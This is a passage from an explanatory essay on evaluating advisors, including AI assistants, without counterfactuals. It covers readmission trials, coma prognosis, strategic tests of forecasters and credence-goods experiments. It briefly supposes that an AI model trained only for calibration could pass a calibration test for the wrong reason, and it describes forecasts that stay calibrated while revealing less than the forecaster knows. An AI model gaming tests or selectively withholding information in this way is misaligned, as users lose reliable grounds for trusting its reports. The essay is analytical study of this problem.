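People who follow advice often differ from people who ignore it. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the Camden data and found that patients who participated more had fewer readmissions. They conclude that the programme had effects that the comparison of whole groups did not detect. Three of the five authors worked for the organisation that ran the programme.

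They may be right, but there is another explanation. Finkelstein and colleagues mention that some patients were hard to reach because they had no telephone or stable home. Such patients are probably also harder to keep out of hospital, with or without a programme. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to identify the comparison patients who would have taken part just as actively, and they can only estimate who those patients were.

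A decision can also agree with advice without being influenced by it. In the Wisconsin study, the judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and in 69.9% when the judge could not. Anyone who credited the formula with every good decision that matched it would mostly be crediting it for decisions the judge would have made anyway.

### Advice that makes itself true or false

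A prediction can bring about the result that people later use to judge it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery, they and his family decide to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prediction was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, and his death looks like evidence that the doctors were right.

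Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists to review the cases of 1,431 comatose patients at one American centre. Most had died after doctors withdrew life support, and the rest had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The specialists estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. At least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, but at 10% or more in only 14.2%. Most of the pessimistic predictions were therefore probably right, although we can't tell which ones from the deaths. The specialists knew that the patients had died, which may have influenced their estimates.

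Doctors can test such predictions better on patients whose life support continues. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days. The study left out anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of the 101 had a good outcome. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. Of the 29 patients who were tested for certain eye reflexes in the first week and later did well, 5 had shown none. Two or more warning signs within 14 days never gave a false alarm. However, at most 33 patients could have revealed one, so by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could still be about 9%.

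A good warning can look mistaken when someone acts on it. If an AI assistant warns a driver that her engine is about to overheat and she stops in time, the engine doesn't overheat.

### Judging advice that nobody followed

All these distortions would disappear if people could see counterfactuals. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether a test could work without them. His main example is a government that makes decisions and an opposition that says what it would have done. The public sees only the results of the government's decisions, but wants to know whether the opposition would have done better. Someone who often overrules her AI assistant faces the same question about its advice.

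In his model, a decision-maker chooses one of several options in each period, and an advisor recommends one. An observer sees the recommendation, the decision-maker's choice, and the result of that choice. Either the advisor or the decision-maker has all the other's information, plus more that leads to better decisions. The observer doesn't know which of them is better informed, or what either of them knows.

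If both simply choose what they think best, even unlimited data may not settle the question. Babichenko shows this with two imaginary worlds in which a safe option always yields 2 and a risky one yields either 1 or 3. The observer sees the same three patterns in both worlds, each a third of the time:

| What the observer sees | Chance that the risky option yields 3, if the advisor knows more | The same chance, if the decision-maker knows more |
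|---|---|---|
| Both choose the safe option | 0% | 40% |
| Only the advisor chooses the risky option | 80% | 40% |
| Both choose the risky option | 80% | 80% |

The two worlds differ only in what the risky option would have yielded when the decision-maker takes the safe one, and nobody observes that. When the decision-maker disagrees with the advisor, following the advice would have yielded 2.6 on average in one world and 1.8 in the other, compared with 2 from the safe option.

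Surprisingly, the observer can do better if both parties are trying to win the test. Babichenko assumes that each cares only about being chosen by the observer. He concentrates on scoring tests, which give every period a score and choose the decision-maker if the average is positive and the advisor if it is negative. With *n* options, his own test works as follows:

- If both choose the same option, the score is *u*, the result of that option.
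- If they choose different options, the score is −*u*/(*n* − 1), where *u* is the result of the decision-maker's option.
- If the average is zero, the decision-maker wins.

All results are positive numbers, so the decision-maker tries to match the advisor's choice and the advisor tries to avoid a match. The decision-maker can hold the average at zero by choosing each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected value. To get these probabilities right, she needs to know at least as much about the options as the advisor does. If she is better informed, she can therefore secure a tie, which counts as a win.

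If the advisor is better informed, he can exploit her mistakes. Suppose the safe option yields 2, the risky one is equally likely to yield 1 or 3, and only he knows which it will be. The options have equal expected values to her, so she chooses each half the time. When the risky option will yield 3, he recommends the safe one, and the expected score is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. When it will yield 1, he recommends the risky one, and the expected score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. She does best by choosing the safe option 60% of the time, but this only raises the average score to −0.4, which still favors him.

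Babichenko's first theorem is that this test identifies the better-informed party in the long run, as long as both parties choose at the same time. This holds even if the options and information change between periods.

However, the test also changes the decisions. The advisor who played against an even split won by always recommending the worse option. The decision-maker has bad incentives too. If both parties know that one option yields 9 and the other yields 1, she will choose the better one only 10% of the time, because choosing it more often would let the advisor predict her choice when the stakes are highest.

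His second theorem shows that other scoring tests share this fault. With two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half the welfare that the decision-maker could achieve by simply choosing well, and tossing a coin already guarantees that half. Roughly speaking, the test can't leave either party with a single choice that is always best for winning. Such a choice would remain best after a small change in what that party knew, so it would reveal too little about their information.

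The third theorem covers the more common situation in which one party reacts to the other. In general, no scoring test works in this situation, whoever goes first. An exception is a choice between a risky option and a safe one with a known result, provided the advisor speaks first. The observer can then score the advisor in the periods when the decision-maker takes the risk, because the results of both options are known. For example, a user might hear her assistant's recommendation before deciding whether to try something new. If she decides first, the test fails, because an advisor who knows that she was too cautious cannot prove it.

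Babichenko also describes ways around these limits. When both parties choose at the same moment, the observer can test them only in increasingly rare periods and reward good results in all the others. This identifies the better-informed party with a probability as close to 1 as the observer likes, without reducing welfare in the long run. The two parties could also take turns making the decisions. Or both could forecast the result of whatever the decision-maker does, so that the observer can compare their forecasts with what happens. A user who overrules her assistant could try this last method by writing down how she expects her plan to turn out, then asking the assistant for its prediction.

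Unlike in the model, real advisors usually want more than to win a test, and each party often knows something the other doesn't. But the result about honest parties doesn't depend on the desire to win, and it is the one closest to an ordinary user's position.

### Repairs, and who can carry them out

Random assignment is the most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without the advice. If people are randomly assigned to receive the advice or not, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has measured. The difference between their results then estimates the average effect of the advice, though not its effect on any particular person.

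Random assignment also partly overcomes selective labels. Outcomes can show that a judge wrongly released someone who then reoffended, but not that a judge wrongly demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well. In the Wisconsin study, chance decided in which cases the judge saw the recommendation, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases three more of these people per 100 cases with the recommendation than without it, the judge must also be demanding cash from three fewer. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore estimate how the advice changed the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself, and they found no significant improvement. The method assumes that the advice affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, so it would fail if, for example, the judge told arrestees their scores and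 they changed their behaviour.

Experiments need many people, and someone has to be willing to withhold the advice from some of them. Even with 800 patients, the Camden trial could not reliably detect a fall in readmissions much smaller than 10 percentage points. No hospital could ethically choose at random whose life support to withdraw.

An organisation can delay its help for some people and still give it to everyone eventually. *Hotspotters Project*, the protocol of a Dutch trial, describes groups of patients starting the programme at different times, after waits of two to eight months. During the wait, the researchers can see how far heavy use of care falls without the programme.

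Adjusting for difficulty requires no experiment. In the example of the two medical advisors, it means dividing actual recoveries by expected ones, which gives 90/90 = 1 for the useless advisor and 70/40 = 1.75 for the skilled one. But someone has to know how many recoveries to expect, and advisors can exploit whatever the adjustment leaves out, as the bypass report cards show.

Natural experiments use differences that arose for reasons other than the study. Dranove and colleagues compared New York and Pennsylvania with states that had no report cards, assuming that patients in both groups of states would otherwise have followed the same trends. Courts that assign cases to judges almost at random also provide natural experiments, because some judges are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, start with the people whom lenient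 judges released. They have an algorithm remove the riskiest people from this group until it is as small as the group a stricter judge released, and then compare the two failure rates. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the result only by changing the decision.

A single user can do little of this. She can find out how often problems like hers clear up without help, and wait when waiting is safe. The radiator leak gives her only one case to learn from, but for a minor problem that keeps coming back, such as a headache, she can toss a coin each time to decide whether to follow her assistant's advice. If the advice raises her success rate from 40% to 70%, she will need about 66 headaches to detect the difference at the usual error rates, which would take about 15 months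 at one a week.

The other repairs need an institution with records of many people. A company whose AI model advises millions could randomly vary the advice with little effort and quickly learn its average effect, at least where outcomes are easy to collect and the advice is safe to vary. But the company would be testing its own product, so users would have reason to want someone independent to see the data.

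## Forecast tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Some advisors state probabilities instead of recommending an action. A weather forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain, or an AI assistant a 70% chance that a used car will last another year. A rain forecast avoids the problem of counterfactuals, because it doesn't change the weather and anyone can see afterwards whether it rained. But the forecaster may have shaped his forecasts to pass the listener's test. Mathematicians and economists have studied this since the 1990s, and have proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass many of the most natural tests.

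### The calibration test

No single day can prove a 70% forecast wrong, because the forecast allows for both rain and no rain. The tester therefore groups days by forecast and works out how often it rained in each group. A forecaster is calibrated if these frequencies match his forecasts in the long run. Here is an invented record of 100 days:

| Forecast | Days with this forecast | Rainy days | Share of days with rain |
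|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 80% | 30 | 27 | 90% |

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022) summarises such a record by averaging the gaps between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of days in each group. Here the gap is 10 percentage points on 30 of the 100 days and zero on the rest, so the average is 3 points. To pass, a forecaster has to bring the average close to zero as the record grows.

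The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that an expert who knows the true probabilities and announces them will pass the test in the long run. If the chance of rain is 80% on each of many days, it will rain on about 80% of them. Pomatto points out in *Calibration and Approachability* that the tester needs no theory of the weather, since Dawid's result holds however the weather works.

### Passing without knowing anything

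In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass the calibration test on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and the paper appeared seven years after its first version.

The forecaster has to choose some of his forecasts at random. Suppose an opponent, whom Hart calls the rainmaker, controls the weather and knows the forecaster's rule. If the rule uses no randomness, the rainmaker can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. It then rains on every day with a 30% forecast and on no day with a 60% forecast, so the average gap is at least 50 points. If the forecaster draws his forecast at random, the rainmaker may know the odds but can't know which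 forecast will be drawn, so he can't reliably make the weather contradict it.

Pomatto describes a simple version in which the forecaster only ever says 25% or 75%. The first stands for any chance up to a half and the second for any chance from a half upwards. He passes if, in the long run, it rains on no more than half of the 25% days and on at least half of the 75% days. He keeps count of two errors. The excess is the number of wet 25% days beyond half, and the shortfall is the number of wet 75% days missing from half. His rule is:

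- If there is no shortfall, say 75%.
- If there is a shortfall but no excess, say 25%.
- If there are both, say 25% with probability *shortfall* / (*excess* + *shortfall*), and otherwise say 75%.

Suppose it rained on 24 of the 40 days he forecast at 25%, an excess of 4 over half, and on 28 of the 60 days he forecast at 75%, a shortfall of 2 from half. For the next day, he says 25% with probability 1/3 and 75% with probability 2/3. If it rains, either the excess grows by half a day or the shortfall shrinks by half a day. The excess is twice as large as the shortfall but half as likely to change, so the two effects balance on average when weighted by the size of the error. They also balance if it stays dry.

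Because of this balance, the sum of the two squared errors grows by no more than a quarter per day on average. After 10,000 days, the errors are typically no larger than about 50 days, or 0.5% of the record. The forecaster uses only his own past results. With a longer list of possible forecasts, the same method gives finer calibration.

### Why other tests fail too

Hart found a short proof of Foster and Vohra's result that also explains why the problem spreads to other tests. It has four steps:

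1. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, he could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. He would then be well calibrated, for the reason Dawid gave.
2. If the number of days and the list of possible forecasts are both limited, the forecaster and the rainmaker are playing a finite game.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to finite games in which players may randomise. If a player has a good enough reply to each of his opponent's strategies, he also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them.
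4. The forecaster therefore has one random strategy that keeps him calibrated whatever the weather does.

The third step is valid here only because the game is finite and the players can randomise. Similar reasoning can fail elsewhere. Hart notes that every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children. The proof also shows that 1,000 days are enough for an expected gap of at most 10 points, and a million days for a gap of at most 1 point.

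Alvaro Sandroni extended the argument in 2003 to a much wider class of tests. His result covers any test that meets two conditions. It must give a verdict by a known date, and a forecaster who announces the true probabilities must have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. A more general minimax theorem then shows that a forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities has one random strategy that passes with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, on every sequence of weather. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing".

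The result depends on the promise to almost never fail a true expert, whatever the truth is. Because of this promise, the forecaster has a good reply to each rainmaker, and the minimax theorem then gives him one strategy that works against them all. The result also depends on how little the tester sees. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) explains that even with an endless record, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that uses only the daily forecasts and the outcomes and almost never fails a true expert. To catch him, the tester has to give up the promise or obtain more information.

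### Asking about days that never happen

A tester can ask the forecaster for a complete theory in advance, rather than only daily forecasts. The theory gives the probability he would state after every possible history, including those that will never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) prove in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that a tester with this information can use a test that passes true experts and that no random strategy is sure to pass.

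Pomatto illustrates the idea with swans. The tester calculates the probability, under any given theory about the colours of successive swans, that the first *n* are white and a later one is black. This probability shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so she can choose an *n* that makes it less than 5%. She rejects the theory if the first *n* swans are white and a later one is black, so a true expert fails less than 5% of the time.

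The value of *n* is 5 for a theory that gives each swan a 50% chance of being white, and 299 for one that gives each a 99% chance. A forecaster who picks one of these two theories at random will fail with either if 299 white swans come before a black one. Whatever mix of theories he picks from, a long enough run of white swans followed by a black one will refute nearly all of them.

But the tester may have to wait a very long time. If the forecaster claims that each swan is white with a probability of 99.9999%, she can't reject his theory until she has seen about 3 million white swans. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that every test that almost never fails a true expert has this problem. An ignorant forecaster can very probably avoid rejection for any given number of periods.

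The forecaster also fails only if events happen to follow one of the sequences that expose him. The paper that proposes the test does not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, and it does not confidently recommend using the test. It would be easier to question an AI model than a person about invented histories, since a tester can run the same version of the model on as many as she likes, but the limit on what she can learn by a fixed date would still apply.

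### Assuming something about the truth

The tester could instead give up the promise to pass a true expert whatever the truth is. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) begins by showing how an ignorant forecaster can exploit that promise. Suppose the tester has her own theory of the weather, and passes a forecaster if his theory gave the observed weather a higher probability than hers did. If each day is either wet or dry, ten days of weather can take 1,024 forms. The forecaster copies her theory, but picks one form at random, declares it impossible, and spreads its probability over the others. His theory then gives each of the other 1,023 a higher probability than hers does, so he has a 99.9% chance of passing.

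The trick fails if the tester accepts only theories that fit something she already knows. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, whatever the earlier weather, but doesn't know what it is. The forecaster may then announce only a single number for that chance. She compares him with an imaginary rival who starts with no idea of the number and uses Bayes' rule to learn it from the weather.

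Suppose it rains on 70 of 100 days. A forecaster who said 70% each day gave this record about 9 times the probability that the rival did, so he passes. One who said 50% gave it less than 1/400 of the rival's probability, so he fails. One who said 60% would just pass, so the tester needs more days to detect errors that small.

Pomatto proves that such a test can work whenever the rival's forecasts can be made very different from every theory the tester allows. This is true, for example, if tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. He also proves that no other kind of test is harder to game than this kind of comparison, given the same amount of data and the same level of protection for true experts.

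Restricting the theories a forecaster may announce doesn't always help. Sandroni and Shmaya consider theories in which the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability. The imaginary rival's forecasts fit this description, so an ignorant forecaster may announce them as his theory. Sandroni and Shmaya show that he can then game any test that uses a finite record, but they construct a test that works with an infinite one.

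A tester who restricts which theories she will consider may be wrong about what is possible. If a true expert's theory falls outside her assumptions, she will reject it without looking at the outcomes. Someone who consults an advisor because she doesn't know the field is poorly placed to make such assumptions.

### Comparing rival forecasters

If two forecasters disagree, a tester can use one's forecasts to expose the other's ignorance. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration, which groups days by the combination of forecasts that the forecasters gave. Suppose it rains every second day. Anna says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while Ben says 50% every day. Ben passes the ordinary calibration test. But he fails cross-calibration, because it always rains on the days when Anna says 100% and he says 50%.

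Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert passes no matter what the other forecasters do, and that false experts fail for all but a small set of possible truths. The set is small in a technical sense that doesn't imply low probability. If no true expert is present, a similar test can still prevent several false experts from all gaming it at once, but it will also fail some true experts.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a simpler comparison in 2008. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies together the probabilities given to what actually happened, and prefers the forecaster with the larger product. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) explains that if only one forecaster knows the true probabilities, either the test identifies that expert or the other's forecasts were close to the expert's.

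Kavaler and Smorodinsky scale the two products so that they add up to one, and treat each forecaster's share as the tester's confidence in that forecaster. They stress that this ranks the forecasters without showing whether either is right. In one of their examples, the true chance of rain is 50%, one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. If five of the first ten days are wet, the first product is about 135 times the second, so the tester is 99% confident in a forecaster who is wrong every day. Two copies of an AI model that give the same forecasts would always get equal shares, however bad the forecasts are.

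Tests that compare forecasters have one advantage over the tests of decision-makers described earlier. Babichenko notes that they typically encourage forecasters to report their most accurate forecasts, whereas his own test rewards bad decisions. But a tester can't rely on comparison if both forecasters may be ignorant. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) cites a proof that two ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test, even with unlimited data.

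### Contracts that only an expert should accept

A tester can offer terms that deter ignorant forecasters at the start, instead of judging their forecasts afterwards. Olszewski and Sandroni suggest paying for a theory and charging a larger penalty if the test rejects it. If ignorant forecasters can game the test, they will accept the offer too, because they expect to pass. If they can't, they should refuse, but only if they judge the offer by the worst that could happen. Those more willing to take risks might still accept.

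Barreras and Riascos avoid the need for a long record by making two forecasters compete. Their contract pays a forecaster the amount by which he beats his rival on a standard accuracy score, plus a small bonus. A forecaster who loses pays instead. An expert who reports honestly can expect at least the bonus. An ignorant forecaster who fears that his rival knows the truth can expect to lose money, even if the contract covers only one event. However, two ignorant forecasters who give identical forecasts always collect the bonus.

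Most of this research defines an expert as someone who already knows the probabilities, but Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define expertise as the ability to find things out. They first show that if experts lack this ability, no contract can separate them from charlatans. A tester doesn't know what experts believe, so she has to offer a contract that is acceptable under every belief an expert might hold, and a charlatan with any of those beliefs will accept it too.

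If experts can learn, the tester can use a simple contract. The forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. In one example, a treatment either works 75% of the time or fails 75% of the time, and only an expert can run a pilot study, which points to the right answer 75% of the time. Someone who thinks both possibilities are equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. The pilot study reduces that chance to 37.5%.

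Suppose the penalty is $800, the payment is $370 and the study costs $40. An expert who is 50% sure that the treatment usually works expects to pay $300 in penalties and $40 for the study, so he expects to gain $30 by accepting. A charlatan with the same beliefs expects to pay $400 in penalties, so he expects to lose $30 and should refuse. But a charlatan who is 60% sure that the treatment usually works will name failure as the less likely outcome. He thinks failure has a 45% chance, so he expects to pay $360 and accepts.

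Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract avoids this problem. If every expert is willing to accept a contract, charlatans with certain beliefs will accept it too. In their simple contract, the charlatans who accept are the confident ones, who may be the advisors a layperson most needs to avoid. The tester also needs to know roughly how much an expert can learn and how much effort that takes, because no single contract works for every level of effort. People who use an AI assistant can rarely set such terms.

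### How far the results matter in practice

These theorems describe a forecaster who sets out to beat the test and wants to pass on every possible sequence. Most advisors do neither. Calibration is easy to fake, as the rule with two forecasts shows, but for other tests the proofs often show only that a winning strategy exists, not how to construct one, as Sandroni and Shmaya stress. Olszewski and Sandroni mention a test by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra that can be beaten in principle, but only with a great deal of computation.

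The forecaster also has to know something about the test in advance. No single strategy can pass every test that uses only forecasts and outcomes, so a tester can gain by keeping her choice secret. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that choosing a test at random isn't enough if the forecaster knows how likely each test is to be chosen.

A company that trained an AI model only to be calibrated might produce a model that passes a calibration test for the wrong reason, even if no one intended to deceive. Calibration also doesn't measure how well a forecaster tells one case from another. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, anyone who knows this figure can say 30% every day and be calibrated.

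An informed advisor can exploit the same weakness. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies experts who pass a calibration test while revealing less than they know. Suppose a dealer has 100 used cars and knows which 50 are sound. Customers will buy any car he gives at least a 50% chance of being sound. He sells 50 cars if he tells the truth about each one, but he sells all 100 if he gives every car a 50% chance, and his forecasts are still perfectly calibrated.

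### Scoring accuracy instead

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. For rain forecasts, rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. A lower score means the forecasts were closer to the outcomes.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability he believes. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if he says 70%. If he says 100% he expects 0.30, and if he says 50% he expects 0.25.

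The score is the sum of two parts. The first is the calibration error, here the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. The second, which Foster and Hart call the refinement score, measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The table compares three forecasters when it rains every other day.

| Forecast before wet days | Forecast before dry days | Calibration error | Refinement score | Brier score |
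|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second forecaster is badly calibrated but much more useful than the perfectly calibrated third, because the second has separated the wet days from the dry ones and only assigned them the wrong probabilities.

Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score can't always be brought down to zero, because it depends on how predictable the events are. If each day's weather is like a coin toss, even a true expert will score about 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% out of ignorance. A tester who required a lower score would fail the expert, although he would pass the calibration test. But in a desert where it rains on 5% of days, someone who says 5% every day scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about tomorrow. Brier scores are therefore most useful for comparing forecasters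 on the same events.

Foster and Hart also show how to correct a badly calibrated forecaster without losing his expertise. They replace each forecast with the percentage of earlier days with the same forecast that had rain. If the forecaster says 70%, and it rained on 40% of the earlier days when he said 70%, they say 40%. They call this "calibeating" because in the long run it improves the Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration error, whatever the weather does. In the table, it would bring the second forecaster's score close to zero after a few days.

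A layperson can use the same method without understanding how her advisor makes forecasts. If her AI assistant gives many repairs a 90% chance of success and only 70% of them succeed, she can treat its next 90% as 70%. She needs enough outcomes at each level of confidence for the correction to be reliable. If the assistant says 90% about every repair, the correction won't help her choose between them, because she will learn only how often repairs succeed in general.

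## Which kinds of bad service show up in the buyer's result

A driver who records her results can learn that 90% of the repairs her AI assistant recommends succeed, but not how many of them were more expensive than necessary. A simple economic model of credence goods shows which kinds of bad service a buyer can recognise from her results, and what might protect her from the rest.

### The standard game

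The buyer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. The seller can find out for free. He offers two treatments. The expensive one costs him 6 and solves either problem, and the cheap one costs him 2 and solves only the small problem. For a leaking car, these could be a new radiator and a new gasket. The buyer gains 10 if the treatment solves her problem and nothing if it doesn't.

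The game has four steps:

1. The seller posts a price for each treatment.
2. The buyer sees the prices and decides whether to go to the seller. If she stays away, she earns 1.6.
3. The seller learns which problem she has and chooses a treatment.
4. He charges her one of the two prices, and she sees whether her problem is gone.

In the table, the joint gain is what the buyer gains from the treatment minus what it costs the seller.

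| Problem | Treatment | What the buyer sees | Joint gain | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cheap | Problem gone | 8 | Right treatment |
| Small | Dear | Problem gone | 4 | Overtreatment |
| Big | Dear | Problem gone | 4 | Right treatment |
| Big | Cheap | Problem remains | −2 | Undertreatment |

A seller can also provide the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one, which economists call overcharging. Of these three kinds of cheating, only undertreatment shows in the result. A buyer whose problem is gone can't tell whether a cheaper treatment would have worked, or whether she received the one on the bill.

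Suppose a seller always gives the cheap treatment, and it fails for half his buyers. Each success then doubles the odds that he is honest rather than this kind of cheat, and five in a row multiply the odds by 32. A seller who always gives the expensive treatment solves every buyer's problem, as an honest seller would. Each of his successes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of them can distinguish him from an honest seller, even if many buyers pool their results.

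She can learn a little more from her bills. An honest seller charges for the expensive treatment half the time, so the chance of his doing so five times in a row is only 1 in 32. But the buyer can work this out only because she knows that half of all problems are big. The driver doesn't know how many leaking cars need a new radiator, just as the customers in Levy's example didn't know how often brakes need replacing.

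In other respects, the game makes learning easier than it usually is. The seller's diagnosis is always correct and the right treatment always works, so a problem that remains proves that he cheated. In real life, a repair can also fail through bad luck.

### What selfish sellers should do

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) work out what should happen when four sellers compete for four buyers. They assume that everyone cares only about their own income, prices are whole numbers, and a seller with no customers earns nothing.

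Without rules, a seller earns the most by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. Buyers expect this. The cheap treatment solves half their problems, so it is worth 5 to them on average. They will pay 3 for it but not 4, because paying 4 would leave them with 1, less than the 1.6 they get by not buying. Sellers make no profit below 3, so they all charge 3.

A liability rule requires the seller to solve the buyer's problem. He still charges the higher price every time, but he now has to give the expensive treatment to buyers with a big problem, which raises his average cost to 4. Competition brings the price down to 5. Every buyer pays the same price, so the seller gains nothing by overtreating. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain, a mechanic who charges one price for both repairs only adds to his own costs if he replaces a car's cooler when a gasket would do.

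A verifiability rule lets the buyer see which treatment she received, but not whether she needed it. The seller can then charge only for what he provided, so his choice depends on each treatment's markup, which is its price minus its cost. If one treatment has a larger markup, he will always sell that one. If the markups are equal, he earns the same from either treatment, and the theory assumes he will be honest.

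A buyer who understands this will look for equal markups. At prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 on either treatment, and the buyer keeps 5 on average after paying to have her problem solved. A seller who earns more from the expensive treatment, and so always gives it, could leave her no more than 3. One who earns more from the cheap treatment, and so always gives that, could leave her no more than 2, so sellers with equal markups win all the customers.

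| Rule | Price of cheap treatment | Price of dear treatment | Average income per buyer | Average income per seller | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never charged | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Liability rule | Never charged | 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Verifiability rule | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

The eight people can earn at most 24 together, and either rule is enough to reach that total. The buyer doesn't need to detect overtreatment in either case, because the prices remove the seller's reason to overtreat.

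### What happened in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory on 936 students in 2011. They made 16 versions of the game by switching four features on or off. The features were the liability rule, the verifiability rule, competition (buyers could choose among four sellers) and reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before). The students played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. After each round, a buyer could tell from her earnings whether the treatment had worked and what she had paid, but she learned nothing about other buyers' experiences.

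In the simplest versions, each buyer faced one randomly assigned, anonymous seller, who could also earn 1.6 by not trading. Theory predicts no trade without a rule, because a buyer would pay at most 3, which would leave even a cheating seller with only 1. With either rule, theory predicts that everyone will trade. A seller without rivals can keep more of the gains, so he should charge 8 under the liability rule, and 6 and 10 under the verifiability rule.

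The table shows what the students did. Efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that they achieved. The undertreatment rate covers buyers with a big problem, and the other two rates cover buyers with a small one.

| | No rule | Liability rule | Verifiability rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | Impossible | 60% | Impossible |
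| Overtreatment | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | Impossible | Impossible |

The liability rule worked almost as well as predicted, while the verifiability rule had no measurable effect. The market without a rule did better than the theory predicts, partly because about a quarter of the sellers gave the right treatment in every round.

Overcharging was very common under the liability rule, but buyers kept trading. It cost them little because the two prices were usually close together, and it didn't stop the treatment from working. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that undertreatment deters buyers more because they can see it and it leaves them with a real loss.

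The verifiability rule failed because sellers set equal markups in only about 4% of cases. They most often set prices of 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which would have given buyer and seller an average of 3 each if the seller had been honest. But at these prices the seller makes 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so he has a reason to undertreat.

Sellers who set equal markups still overtreated 40% of the buyers with a small problem. The economists think some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either treatment, but a buyer with a small problem keeps 6 if he sells her the cheap one and 2 if he sells her the expensive one. He can therefore make their incomes equal, without earning less himself, by selling her the expensive treatment, which she doesn't need.

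Buyers reacted to the failures they could see. Without a liability rule, they traded again in the next round 57% of the time after a successful treatment and 32% after undertreatment. But they learned slowly, because a buyer with a small problem gets a good result even from a seller who always undertreats. Buyers earned about 1 per round on average in these markets, less than they would have earned by not trading.

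### Recognisable and competing sellers

Letting buyers recognise sellers had a weak effect. With no rule and no competition, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment barely changed, at 56%, so buyers trusted sellers more without receiving better treatment.

Reputation improved the market much more in earlier experiments on experience goods than in the credence-goods game. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that every buyer in the earlier experiments needed high quality, so buyers always caught a seller who cheated. In the credence-goods game some cheating stays hidden, which makes a good reputation less valuable. Each buyer in that game also knew only her own history with a seller, and they leave open whether public information would work better.

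Competition lowered prices by about 2 and drew many more buyers into the market, but without a rule it didn't improve their treatment. With competition alone, undertreatment was 73% and efficiency was 13%.

The verifiability rule worked better when combined with competition and reputation. With both, undertreatment fell from 60% to 36% and efficiency rose from 16% to 46%, but overtreatment rose from 5% to 19%. Some sellers may have switched to overtreatment because buyers couldn't see it. Prices may also explain the shift, since competition brought the two markups closer together and so made undertreatment less tempting.

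### Garages, dentists and taxis

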